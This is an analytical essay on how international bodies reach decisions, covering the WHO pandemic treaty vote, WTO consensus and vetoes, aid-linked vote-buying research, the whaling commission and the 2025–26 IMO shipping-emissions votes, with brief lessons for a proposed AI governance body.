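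The treaty also gives WHO no authority to change national laws, ban travellers, or impose vaccination or lockdowns. According to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025), negotiators included this assurance because of false claims online that WHO was trying to take control from governments. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., still told the Assembly by video that the treaty would "lock in" the failings of WHO's pandemic response.

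### 124 votes to none

Most governments hoped to adopt the treaty without a vote. Cullinan (2025), in *Country After Country Endorse Pandemic Agreement in Enormous Show of Support*, reports that 173 members had asked to speak in Committee A, where every member of the Assembly has a seat. Slovakia insisted on a vote. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, a critic of COVID-19 vaccines, said publicly that WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had urged him not to ask for one.

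On 19 May 2025, 124 members voted in favour by show of hands, none voted against and 11 abstained. Third World Network counts another 46 as absent. The Assembly's Rule 69, reproduced in *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024), leaves out abstentions, so 83 votes were enough.

The treatment of abstentions made no difference this time. If all 57 members that abstained or stayed away had voted against, the treaty would still have received 68.5 per cent of the votes. The United States did not take part, but its vote could not have changed the result either.

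Reports agree on ten of the abstaining members: Bulgaria, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. IISD names Egypt as the eleventh, while Third World Network, citing unnamed sources, names Guatemala. Egypt seems more likely because its delegate complained after the count that members should have reached a decision by consensus.

Slovakia argued that the treaty was legally incomplete because members had not yet written the annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. The objection was reasonable, though Slovakia had not raised it during the talks. Bulgaria disliked the process for negotiating the annex, and Israel had concerns about the sharing system itself. Paraguay wanted clearer responsibilities and secure funding, and would wait for the annex before judging the treaty. Poland had not finished its domestic review.

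Italy abstained to stress that states are sovereign in public health. Russia also raised sovereignty and complained of attempts to turn the treaty into a tool of coercion that served some countries' industries. Iran thought the treaty demanded too little and wanted binding commitments on access to medicines and technology. It also objected that the text ignored how sanctions affect health systems. Governments with such different complaints could hardly have negotiated changes as a bloc.

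The abstentions of Jamaica and the Netherlands were more surprising. Jamaica had spoken in favour of the treaty on behalf of 22 countries in the Americas, and a Dutch diplomat, Roland Driece, had co-chaired the negotiations until July 2024.

Each government voted for itself in Committee A, and five of those that abstained were members of the EU, which had helped write the text and had pressed hard for a quick agreement. Schouten and colleagues report that EU negotiators had threatened to walk out over voting rights under the future treaty. They wanted the EU to be able to cast its members' votes even when those members were absent, so that one delegate could cast up to 27 votes.

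The full Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus the next day. The abstaining governments had put their reservations on record and had no need to block a treaty they could decline to join.

### An adopted treaty that nobody can sign

The vote did not bind any government, including the 124 that voted in favour. Under the resolution, states can sign the treaty only after the Assembly has adopted the annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). The treaty then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. In June 2025, Greenup, Morich and colleagues warned in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* that this could take years. The resolution calls for governments to follow the treaty voluntarily if a pandemic starts before it enters into force.

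Under the treaty, manufacturers that take part in PABS would make available to WHO during a pandemic a target of 20 per cent of their production as they produce it, at least half of that as a donation. A company making 100 million doses a month would aim to provide 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. The annex must still specify how companies join, what they must sign and which laboratories and databases may handle the material.

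Members were supposed to finish the annex for the Assembly of May 2026 but did not. They gave themselves until the Assembly of May 2027, or a special session in 2026 if they could agree sooner (WHO, *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026). In September they were still negotiating basic definitions, including what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). On 13 November they reaffirmed the May 2027 deadline (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

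The delay creates a legal problem. Members have eighteen months to act on a new convention. If that period began on 20 May 2025, it ends on 20 November 2026, before any government can sign. A government could argue that the period should start only when the annex is complete, since the annex is part of the treaty.

### The American letter and the American exit

Unlike the treaty, amendments to the health regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time. The Assembly adopted the latest amendments by consensus in June 2024, when the Biden administration was still taking part. They introduced a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the Pandemic Agreement also uses. Members had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments.

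Kennedy and Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the American rejection on 18 July. They argued that the amendments would let WHO interfere in American health policy, although the power to order a lockdown stays with governments. The United States was still a member, so the amendments would have bound it if it had not responded. Even with its departure planned, it had to reject them to avoid being bound, because a state outside WHO can still be a party to the regulations. The amendments took effect for most other countries that September.

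Leaving WHO was legally less straightforward, because its Constitution has no clause on withdrawal. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress passed a joint resolution, reprinted in *WHO constitution* (1946), that reserved the right to leave on one year's notice but required the country to pay its dues for the current financial year in full. Trump first gave notice in 2020, but President Biden cancelled it before it took effect. Trump's second notice took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million, so it left without meeting Congress's condition.

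The other members had no practical way to collect the money, as with unpaid contributions to the UN. The Assembly may suspend the vote of a member that is behind on its payments, but this puts little pressure on a member that is leaving.

WHO lost much more than the unpaid dues. The United States had been its largest contributor and gave about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023, most of it voluntarily. WHO had planned a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026 and 2027. In May 2025, with the American withdrawal under way, the Assembly approved $4.2 billion, as WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) reports, and raised members' dues by 20 per cent. By late 2025 WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff.

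The Assembly can vote to raise dues but not to replace voluntary gifts. Its members therefore want dues to cover half of the core budget by 2030–31, according to PAHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes* (2025). That would make WHO less dependent on any one donor's goodwill. It would also make China more important, which owes the largest dues now that the United States has left and which promised WHO another $500 million over five years.

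### What staying out costs

The United States has no legal duty under the treaty adopted in May 2025, and it would have had none if it had attended the vote and lost. Any practical harm to it depends on whether other countries' rules apply to American companies anyway.

The tobacco convention shows that a treaty can affect companies from countries that have not ratified it. Philip Morris International, an American company, used Swiss subsidiaries to challenge Uruguay's strict rules on cigarette packets under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. Uruguay had ratified the tobacco convention, but the United States and Switzerland had not. The arbitrators treated the convention as a point of reference for judging whether Uruguay's rules were reasonable, and in 2016 they rejected the company's claims.

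PABS could affect American companies more directly, though the United States has no vote on its rules. Under a 2011 WHO arrangement that covers only influenza, vaccine makers already promise a share of their pandemic production in return for virus samples. If the annex does the same for other diseases, a company in New Jersey might have to sign a contract with WHO to get samples, whether or not its government belongs to the organization. GenBank, a large public collection of genetic sequences run by the US government, lets people use its data without registering. If members require databases to identify their users, GenBank will have to change its practice or do without WHO's recognition.

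These drawbacks are still hypothetical, and the United States has ways to avoid them. Since late 2025 it has negotiated health-aid agreements directly with African governments and has sought access to pathogen samples in return. A government that relies on American money for its clinics may find these terms hard to refuse. If enough countries accept, American companies could get the samples without sharing vaccines through WHO.

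Countries that share pathogens have some leverage because vaccine makers need material from their territory. For an AI treaty to influence companies in a state that stayed out, countries without frontier AI would need something comparable, such as customers or data that developers cannot easily do without.

Vaccine makers also have leverage. Japan warned the Assembly that without industry support the treaty would be "a castle in the air", and Switzerland wants companies' participation to be voluntary. Developing countries may have enough votes to adopt a much stricter annex, but they would gain little from it if vaccine makers did not take part. They have therefore kept negotiating for a text that the vaccine-producing countries can accept.

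## Consensus in formally equal bodies

Governments with enough votes to win often choose not to hold a vote. The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives each of its 166 members one vote, but since it opened in 1995 they have almost always decided by consensus instead of voting.

Suppose 120 of the 166 members attend a meeting, and 70 like a proposal while 50 dislike it. If the 50 keep quiet, the proposal passes by consensus, but it would fail under strict unanimity. If just one of the 50 objects aloud, there is no consensus, although the proposal could still pass by a simple majority vote of 70 to 50. The 46 absent members cannot object, which matters to governments with few diplomats in Geneva.

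### What one objection does

The UN General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote. In 2024, 95 of 342 draft resolutions (28 per cent) needed a vote, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, which cites a US State Department report. The Assembly approved the terms of reference for its AI panel without a vote in August 2025, according to a list from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025).

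Votes have probably become more common since then. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* (2025) reports 20 recorded votes in one day on resolutions about social and human rights questions. A News Arena India article counts more than 300 resolutions since January 2025, 187 of them apparently put to a vote, which would be well over half. But its figures may be unreliable, because it also claims that the United States opposed no resolution in 2024, although the United States voted against the one on Palestinian membership that year.

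In the General Assembly, a state that objects can usually only force a vote, which it often loses. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2026) lists a March 2026 vote in which a resolution on International Coffee Day passed 150 to 1. Sponsors still value consensus enough to make sacrifices for it. The United Nations reported that in December 2025, after two delegations proposed amendments to a yearly resolution on humanitarian aid that had passed by consensus for 33 years, its chief negotiator withdrew the text.

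At the WTO, by contrast, an objection usually blocks a decision, because members refuse to vote. Ehlermann and Ehring (2005) point out in *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* that the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, mentioned voting but not consensus. GATT members gradually stopped voting and decided by consensus instead. The WTO's founding agreement made this practice the rule in 1994 but kept voting for cases in which consensus fails.

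Wolfe and Ungphakorn (2025), in *On the Rocks*, know of only one WTO vote, on Ecuador's membership in 1995, and they call that vote a mistake. When members could not agree on a director-general in 1999, they refused to vote because they feared it would lead to votes on larger matters. WTO rules limit tariffs and farm subsidies and require countries to protect patents for at least 20 years. Wolfe and Ungphakorn argue that a government outvoted on such a rule would simply not comply, and that the system would collapse as a result.

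Governments and campaigners disagree about whom consensus helps. In 2020 a group of academics and activists wanted the WTO to suspend patent rules on COVID-19 products by a three-quarters vote. They saw consensus as a way for rich countries to overrule the majority. In 2024 the African, Caribbean and Pacific governments argued that consensus protects the smallest and poorest members from the powerful.

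### How large markets shape a consensus

Richard Steinberg, a law professor who once worked for the US Trade Representative, sides with the campaigners on this point. His *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) distinguishes two ways of reaching consensus. In law-based bargaining, governments respect each other's right to object, so the result leaves nobody worse off and the gains are roughly balanced. In power-based bargaining, they use pressure unrelated to the voting rules. Every member still has the same right to object, but some can penalize others for using it. Steinberg calls this "invisibly weighting" the process.

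His argument starts from the fact that members have equal votes but do not use them. Developing countries made up half of those that negotiated the GATT and later became a large majority of its members, but this gave them little power because decisions were not put to a vote. A government's influence depends instead on what it can offer or withhold, which in trade is mainly access to its market.

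Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, measures members' power by economic size. In the GATT's early years, the United States produced about 65 per cent of the members' combined GDP. By 1973 its share was below 40 per cent, while the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the EU, had more than 20 per cent. Either could have frightened almost any exporter by threatening to close its market, but most other members could not make a comparable threat.

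Members with large markets also controlled what the others had to decide on. From the mid-1970s, American and EC officials regularly consulted each other first and then often brought in Canada and Japan. The four often presented the other members with a finished decision. Wider talks took place in the "Green Room", the director-general's meeting room, which holds about 20 ambassadors. In October 1991 the GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, told the chairmen of seven negotiating groups to produce clean texts by the end of the month. SUNS (1991), a news service sympathetic to developing countries, reported that he had American and EC backing. A government outside these meetings could still object, but only after the others had nearly finished the text and built it around their own compromises.

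Steinberg's account leaves room for weaker states to have influence. He finds that governments launched rounds of trade talks through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining. An objection could also halt a round halfway. In Montreal in December 1988, a refusal in the Green Room brought the American and EC plans to "a dead halt", according to SUNS (1988). But a round produced binding law only at its end, and by then states with large markets could make refusal very damaging for weaker ones.

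Powerful states could have asked for votes weighted by trade. Steinberg thinks they kept consensus partly because they learned in open meetings what other governments wanted and would accept, which helped them draft a package that could pass. Consensus also let them respect sovereign equality in form while using their power in practice, which he calls "organized hypocrisy".

### The end of the Uruguay Round

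Steinberg's main example is the Uruguay Round, the trade talks of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO. Under the old GATT, a member had to give every other member the best tariff treatment it gave to anyone. Developing countries could therefore benefit from tariff cuts that countries with large markets negotiated with each other, even though most developing countries kept their own markets fairly closed. They could also decline to join additional agreements.

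According to Steinberg (2009), the United States and the EC agreed in 1991 on a plan their negotiators called "the power play". Both would withdraw from the GATT of 1947 and sign a new GATT with the same content. Legally it would be a separate treaty, so their promises of equal treatment under the old one would end. They would renew those promises only to countries that accepted the whole WTO package, including several agreements that most developing countries had previously refused.

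Suppose, for illustration, that the old GATT is worth 10 to a developing country, the new package is worth 7, and losing secure access to the American and European markets would leave it with 2. While the old GATT is available, the country does better by refusing the package. Once the Americans and Europeans leave the old GATT, the country can only choose between 7 and 2, so it accepts. No delegation objects, and the result is a consensus, although the country is worse off than it was under the old GATT.

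The United States and the EC needed no extra votes for this, because other members' right to object to a new treaty did not include a right to stop them from leaving the old one.

The round was also a bargain. Wolfe and Ungphakorn describe trade-offs within the package, such as new rules on intellectual property in return for lower barriers to textiles. Some developing countries may have preferred the whole package to the old GATT and signed willingly. Steinberg gives strong evidence of what the Americans and Europeans intended, but this does not show how many governments would have refused the package without their plan. No government could choose between the package and the old GATT with its largest members still in it.

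By 2009 Steinberg thought the two powers could no longer repeat the manoeuvre. Developing countries had learned to negotiate on many issues together, which made it harder to win one over with a concession on a single issue. The United States had also signed separate trade agreements with 15 countries, and the EC with about 40. These partners would keep their market access even if both powers left the WTO.

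A separate agreement protects a small country from a large country's threat to leave the WTO only if the large country keeps to that agreement. This protection is weaker than it looked in 2009. Wolfe and Ungphakorn note that President Trump's tariffs broke the free trade agreement with Canada and Mexico that he had renegotiated.

### India and an agreement among 126 members

At the WTO's ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi in February 2024, 126 members asked the others to add an agreement on investment facilitation to the WTO's rules. The agreement was meant to make investing easier for foreign companies, and it would have bound only the members that joined it. Ninety of the 126 were developing countries, according to *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* by Van den Bossche (2025), a former chair of the WTO's appeals court. India objected, and the request failed. South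 Africa and Türkiye later joined India, and the supporters failed again at several meetings over the following year.

India objected because it opposes WTO talks that not all members have approved and wants the organization to deal first with older demands from developing countries. It also argues that the WTO can add only "trade agreements" in this way, which an agreement on investment may not be. A country outside such an agreement has no duty to follow it, but may reasonably expect pressure to join later under rules it did not help to write.

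Steinberg's account of the 1990s does not explain this result. The United States and the EC had closed a round despite the reluctance of many governments, but now three-quarters of the members could not overcome the opposition of one. However, India is far from a typical developing country. Wolfe and Ungphakorn observe that large countries can block a decision alone, while small ones usually do so in groups. Having to defend a veto in public might frighten a small government but would hardly trouble India. Ehlermann and Ehring also find that some members are better able to maintain a veto than others.

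Blocking does not always win concessions, even for India. In 2014 it held up an agreement on customs procedures, although it had no complaint about the text, to get better terms for its public food stocks, and it got them. Ten years later it pressed the same demand by blocking a plan for further talks on agriculture and got nothing, probably because the other members had badly wanted the customs agreement, while the later plan would only have produced two more years of talks.

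The United States has made even greater use of its right to object. Under the GATT, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO reversed this rule, so a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But members still appoint the judges of the appeals court by ordinary consensus, and the United States began to block appointments. The court has had no judges since November 2020. A government that loses a dispute can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because the court cannot hear the case.

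By April 2025, supporters had proposed new appointments 86 times, most recently on behalf of 130 members, and the United States had refused each time. It had regained much of the veto it gave up when it joined the WTO. Consensus favoured the strong in this case because the United States wanted to block a decision, and blocking one takes much less power than getting other countries to accept a new agreement.

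WTO members can sometimes avoid a veto. Some have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. About 70 members also negotiated rules on the regulation of services and added them to their own lists of commitments, a step that did not require the consent of the whole membership. India and South Africa delayed the change but could not stop it.

### The reform proposals of 2026

WTO members submitted many proposals on decision-making before and after their 2026 ministerial conference. In *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, Naidu (2026) compares these proposals for the South Centre, an organization of developing countries. Every submission she reviews supports consensus, but several would make it much harder for one member to block the rest.

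| Proposal | Supporters | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Milder ways to handle disagreement, such as mediation, abstention or giving reasons for an objection | Australia, China, the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with some support from the African Group | Mostly changes in practice or procedure |
| Voting when consensus fails | Australia | No amendment, if members accept that the present rules allow it |
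| An easier test for procedural decisions than for important ones | Australia and the EU | An amendment that all members accept, or a disputed reinterpretation by three-quarters of them |
| No veto for one or a few members over agreements among others | Argentina, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States | An amendment that all members accept |
| No change to the consensus rule | India, the African Group and the least developed countries, among others | Nothing |

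Under Argentina's proposal, among the most detailed, once an agreement met certain criteria and enough members had joined it, a member that still objected would have to name a vital national interest in writing and prove its case. Australia would let procedural decisions pass unless an important part of those concerned kept opposing them, a test it takes from the International Organization for Standardization.

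The most important changes are also the hardest to make. Two-thirds of the members, or 111, can send an amendment to governments for acceptance. But an amendment to the consensus rule, or to the rule on adding agreements, takes effect only when all 166 have accepted it. India could therefore block any amendment that would end its veto.

Reinterpreting the rules takes only three-quarters of the members, or 125, so the 126 supporters of the investment agreement would have had just enough votes. But the WTO's founding agreement forbids interpretations that undermine its amendment rules, and Naidu concludes that supporters therefore can't use reinterpretation to add the agreement. She adds that if members reopen the rule on adding agreements, developing countries can ask in return for amendments they have long sought.

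Procedural changes are easier to make, but they can do harm. Under a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. A small delegation, unlike a large one, may not be able to read every proposal in time, and the other members will treat its silence as consent.

The United States proposes a way around the veto that needs no amendment at first. A group of members would conclude an agreement outside the WTO, apply it for a fixed period and only then ask to bring it into the WTO. If another member objected, the agreement would stay outside.

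Some WTO members are already testing something similar with an agreement on electronic commerce. Its supporters twice asked the WTO to add it to the rules in 2025 and failed both times. Sixty-six members then concluded it alongside the 2026 conference and now run it under interim arrangements with help from WTO institutions. Naidu questions whether the WTO has the authority to support an agreement it has not adopted. An agreement entirely outside the WTO would avoid that problem, but its members would lose access to the WTO's dispute settlement system.

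### Who can do without an agreement

Consensus favours powerful states when they can get what they want alone or with a few partners, and other states would suffer if left out. The United States and the EC were in this position at the end of the Uruguay Round. Consensus favours any objector when the supporters need the whole membership's approval and the objector can accept the status quo. India could do without the investment agreement, while the agreement's supporters had no alternative to putting it in the WTO's rules. A small state that depends on one of the supporters for trade or aid may have the same legal right to object but be unable to use it.

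The same government can do without an agreement on one subject and need one on another. WAICO is meant to try for consensus before voting. In an AI body that decided by consensus, a member with frontier AI could block limits on training by objecting, since it can build such systems without any agreement. But if it wanted a common safety standard, other members could hold it up and demand access to models or chips. The large AI powers might then write the standard among themselves and offer access only to countries that adopted it, much as the United States and the EC did with their markets.

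The minutes of a meeting seldom show which side had the power, because governments stay silent both when they are content and when they have given in. Comparing successive drafts would reveal more. If the large states rewrite their text to meet an objection, the objector had some power. If the text stays the same and the objection disappears after a threat to close a market, consensus probably hid coercion. The effect of a veto also depends on what the proposal's supporters do next. If the members of the electronic commerce agreement get most of its benefits without the WTO's approval, the objections will have done them little harm.

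Researchers would also need to know what governments promised or threatened in private, and few governments publish that. Recorded votes at least show which governments changed sides, so researchers can compare those changes with the aid each government received.

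## Aid, threats and the buying of votes

In 2008 Iran paid the Solomon Islands $200,000, or about 40 cents per inhabitant, in exchange for future votes against Israel in the UN General Assembly. At the same rate India's vote would have cost more than $450 million, although the two countries' votes count equally.

A small state's vote counts as much as a large state's, but it is cheaper to buy because a small state needs less. A gift of $6 million equals about a tenth of Tuvalu's annual economic output, and the US federal government spends that much in half a minute. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008), in *Does US aid buy UN general assembly votes?*, suggest that this may be one reason a country's population has surprisingly little effect on how much aid it gets.

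It is much harder to show that money changed a vote. Suppose a donor gives $10 million each to 20 governments that agree with it and nothing to 20 that do not. Aid and votes would match perfectly, but the donor might only be rewarding friends who would vote the same way if the aid stopped. To show that the donor bought votes, a researcher needs evidence that some governments would have voted differently without the money.

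Donors can also punish states that vote against them. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Yemen refused in the Security Council to support the use of force against Iraq, and it then lost American aid. The cut came too late to change Yemen's vote, but it may have influenced other governments the next time the United States wanted their support.

### What a Security Council seat is worth

Ten of the Security Council's fifteen members serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately, so each gains a valuable vote and then loses it on a fixed date. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses this timetable to compare each developing country's aid during its term with its aid in other years, from 1946 to 2001. Because each country is compared with itself, an ally that always received a lot of American aid would not distort the result.

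"How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" found that American aid to a country was 59 per cent higher while it sat on the Council, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The average country in the data received about $26 million a year from the United States, in 1996 prices, so the increase would be worth roughly $16 million. Development aid from the UN rose by 8 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance.

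The variation in aid is more convincing evidence of vote-buying than the averages. Security Council members got no extra American aid in years when the *New York Times* wrote little about the Council. In the third of years with the most coverage, their aid rose by nearly 170 per cent. Governments start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they can hardly time their terms to coincide with a crisis. Aid was also normal in the year before a country's election to the Council, about twice the normal level in the second year of its term, and close to normal again soon after the term ended. If membership had only drawn donors' attention to the country's poverty, they would have had no reason to cut the aid so quickly.

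Kuziemko and Werker give good evidence that the United States spent more on governments whose votes were valuable, but they did not study how those governments voted, so they do not show that the spending won votes. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States reportedly promised temporary members "rich rewards" for their support, but it could not find enough votes, and the sponsors withdrew the resolution.

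Governments pay a lot for temporary members' votes, even though these votes have little chance of changing the result. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation by Barry O'Neill that, by this measure, each permanent member has 19.6 per cent of the Council's voting power and each temporary member less than 0.2 per cent. But a government about to go to war may also want a large majority, because it makes the war look more legitimate.

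Candidates for the Council have a reason to spend money too, since they need two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states giving more foreign aid are more likely to win a seat. They may be buying support, or generous donors may be better liked. The Assembly elects Council members by secret ballot, so a government can take a candidate's money and still vote for someone else.

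### American aid and votes in the General Assembly

In the mid-1980s Congress required the State Department to report how countries vote at the UN on issues important to the United States, and told the American aid agency to consider these records when allocating aid.

Dreher and colleagues compared American aid with the UN votes of 143 countries between 1973 and 2002. To separate the effect of aid from that of friendship with the United States, they used aid from Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which earlier research had found to depend on need rather than on UN votes. When these four donors give a country more, its needs have probably grown, and the United States tends to give it more as well. Dreher and colleagues estimated the effect on votes using only this part of American aid, which friendship should not have caused.

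The study found that aid for specific projects, such as a school or a power line, had no clear effect on how governments voted. Aid that governments could spend more freely increased their agreement with the United States, but only slightly, with 1 per cent more aid raising agreement by 0.03 per cent. If the same ratio held for larger changes, doubling this aid would lead a government that votes with the United States 20 per cent of the time to do so 20.6 per cent of the time, or less than one more vote in a hundred. An earlier version of the study found that direct support for a government's budget had more than twice its usual effect on votes that the State Department considered important. Aid from the other large Western economies and Japan showed no comparable pattern.

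Even this small effect is uncertain. Aid from the four northern donors predicted American aid less well than statisticians usually require. The method also isolates American aid that responds to need, while a bribe is given for political reasons. If aid that responds to need changes votes, the most likely explanation is that governments fear losing it.

The American political scientists David Carter and Randall Stone looked for signs that this fear was justified, using aid data from 1985 to 2001 for 136 countries and the votes that the State Department considered important. They used the amount of aid the United States had already committed to each country to predict how much it would pay out in a year. They counted a punishment when a government voted against the United States and then received unusually little aid, and a reward when it voted with the United States and then received an unusually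 large amount.

By this measure the United States punished 4.6 per cent of votes against it and rewarded 7 per cent of votes in its favour. But about 2.5 per cent of payments would be unusually low by chance, and another 2.5 per cent unusually high, so perhaps half of the apparent punishments and a third of the apparent rewards were due to chance.

Carter and Stone mainly wanted to explain why democracies voted with the United States on 41 per cent of the important votes and other states on 29 per cent. Their model suggests that democracies disliked American positions more than other states did, and complied because of American threats and promises rather than shared values. The United States was more likely to act on these with democracies than with dictatorships, because its aid to dictatorships mostly served purposes it could not easily give up, such as military bases or regional stability.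 Carter and Stone counted a punishment or reward in nine of Pakistan's eleven years of democracy between 1988 and 1998, and in one of its seven years of authoritarian rule.

Other researchers doubt parts of this account. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (Chiou, Hug and Høyland, 2019), an unfinished draft, repeats an earlier analysis and concludes that some of the earlier findings probably came from a badly specified model. Poor governments may also change their votes for reasons unrelated to donors. *Why do state change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?* finds that many small, poor states lack the capacity to develop a position on every resolution, so their votes shift as they work out what matters to them. But it also finds that aid-dependent states vote less consistently.

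Even if Carter and Stone are right, the extra votes could make the United States look less isolated but could not defeat a resolution. All of the important resolutions passed comfortably, including the roughly three-quarters that the United States voted against. On those, the typical aid recipient had only a one in eight chance of voting with the United States.

In a 2018 study of Chinese finance in Africa, Axel Dreher and four colleagues found that foreign policy, including how African governments voted in the General Assembly, helped explain where China sent grants and cheap loans. Economic interests better explained its loans on commercial terms. As with American aid, China could be paying for votes or favoring governments that already agree with it.

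### Recruiting members to the whaling commission

A government that needs more votes can also bring in new voters. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) gives each member one vote and accepts any state, including landlocked ones such as Mongolia and Switzerland. Changing the limits on whaling requires three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1982, after many states with no whaling industry had joined, the commission adopted a ban on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions.

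Japan, which wanted to end the ban, then gained support in the same way. From the 1990s several Caribbean, West African and Pacific states joined or became active in the commission, voted with Japan and received Japanese aid, much of it for fisheries. In 2000 Dominica's environment minister, Atherton Martin, resigned over his government's vote against a whale sanctuary in the South Pacific and accused Japan of using aid as pressure. The next year a senior Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, told Australia's public broadcaster that Japan had no military power to use and relied on diplomacy and aid to win support. Japan's government denied that it bought votes.

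Komatsu's remark is unusually direct evidence of an official's intent, but it does not prove that the aid decided any country's vote. An island that depends on fishing may not want foreign governments to ban the hunting of sea animals, regardless of who pays for its harbour. Recruitment also makes the effect of aid harder to measure. A state that joins in order to vote with Japan never changes its vote, so comparing its votes before and after it received aid would show no change.

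In 2006 Japan's side won a declaration that the ban on commercial whaling was no longer necessary, by 33 votes to 32. The declaration had no legal force. Lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, and Japan never came close. It lost an important vote in 2018, by 27 to 41, then left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Under a three-quarters rule, a buyer must also win over governments that care about the issue, and aid is less likely to sway them.

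### The shipping vote of October 2025

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has 176 members. In April 2025, 63 of them voted for the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gases from large ships. Ships whose emissions exceeded a limit would pay a charge. The money would reward cleaner ships and help countries vulnerable to climate change.

The plan needed a two-thirds majority of the voting parties to the underlying treaty, which regulates pollution from ships. Even after adoption, states with more than half of the world's registered shipping tonnage can overturn such a decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). This rule gives unusual weight to Liberia and Panama, two opponents of the plan that have small economies but very large ship registers.

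The ship inspection company Bureau Veritas reports that delegates also argued over whether a government that did nothing after adoption should count as accepting the rules, as it would under the proposed procedure. Some delegations wanted each government to have to accept the rules expressly, which would have made it much easier to stay out.

The United States had walked out of the talks in April. In *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, published in August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025) called for the defeat of what they considered a global carbon tax. On 10 October, a week before the vote, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and two other cabinet members threatened countries that supported the plan. The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* lists extra port fees for their ships, visa restrictions for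 crews, investigations that could end with a ban on ships from certain countries, penalties linked to US government contracts, and sanctions on individual officials. American officials also threatened tariffs.

Such threats cost almost nothing when they work, whereas a donor has to deliver the aid it promised. The United States had also cut its foreign aid sharply by then, so it had less aid to withhold, but nearly every shipping company still wanted to use American ports. Chips and cloud services could give the United States similar leverage in an AI body, since American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

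On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the meeting for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). Some of the governments that voted for the delay had voted for the plan in April. Since only 49 members opposed the delay, at least 14 of the 63 that had backed the plan did not vote against delaying it. The motion would have failed if five of the 57 had voted the other way. American pressure on General Assembly votes had mostly affected the size of a defeat, but in this vote a few governments could decide the result.

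The delay was also easier to support than a rejection. A government that voted for the delay could avoid American penalties and still tell island states that it favoured the plan, without having to say which consideration mattered more.

The threats probably moved some votes, but other motives may also explain the change. Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed the plan for their own reasons. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained although most of the EU supported the plan. China openly supported the plan before the meeting but voted for the delay, according to London Maritime Academy (2025), a training company. China is much harder to frighten with visa rules than a small island state is, so it probably had other reasons. To separate these motives, researchers could check whether the governments that changed sides depended more on American ports,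 visas and trade than the governments that kept their positions.

### Another year without a vote

When the IMO's environment committee met again in London in late April 2026, neither side forced a vote. *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) puts support for the plan at between 55 and 59 states. With 59 votes in favour, the plan would win a two-thirds majority only if no more than 29 states voted against it. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) describes the opposing group as about as large as the group of supporters, so an early vote would probably have failed.

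The delegates kept the plan as the main text for negotiation and also agreed to discuss alternatives, including some without a charge on emissions. Both sides claimed success. The State Department's *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (Pigott, 2026) argued that American diplomats had forced the IMO to consider these alternatives. The plan's supporters pointed out that their text had survived.

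By September the plan's prospects seemed better. Observers cited in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* thought at least two-thirds of states now favoured central pricing with rewards for early adopters. But the talks were held in private, and a government that supports a general approach in a working group may not vote for a particular text after another American warning.

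The IMO had set aside 4 December 2026 to resume the adjourned meeting. Five more days of negotiation in November failed to settle the remaining differences. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) explains that the committee then extended its regular session through 4 December, which left no time for the vote. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports that adoption is now postponed until October 2027. If members prefer a weaker plan, they would have to approve its text in April.

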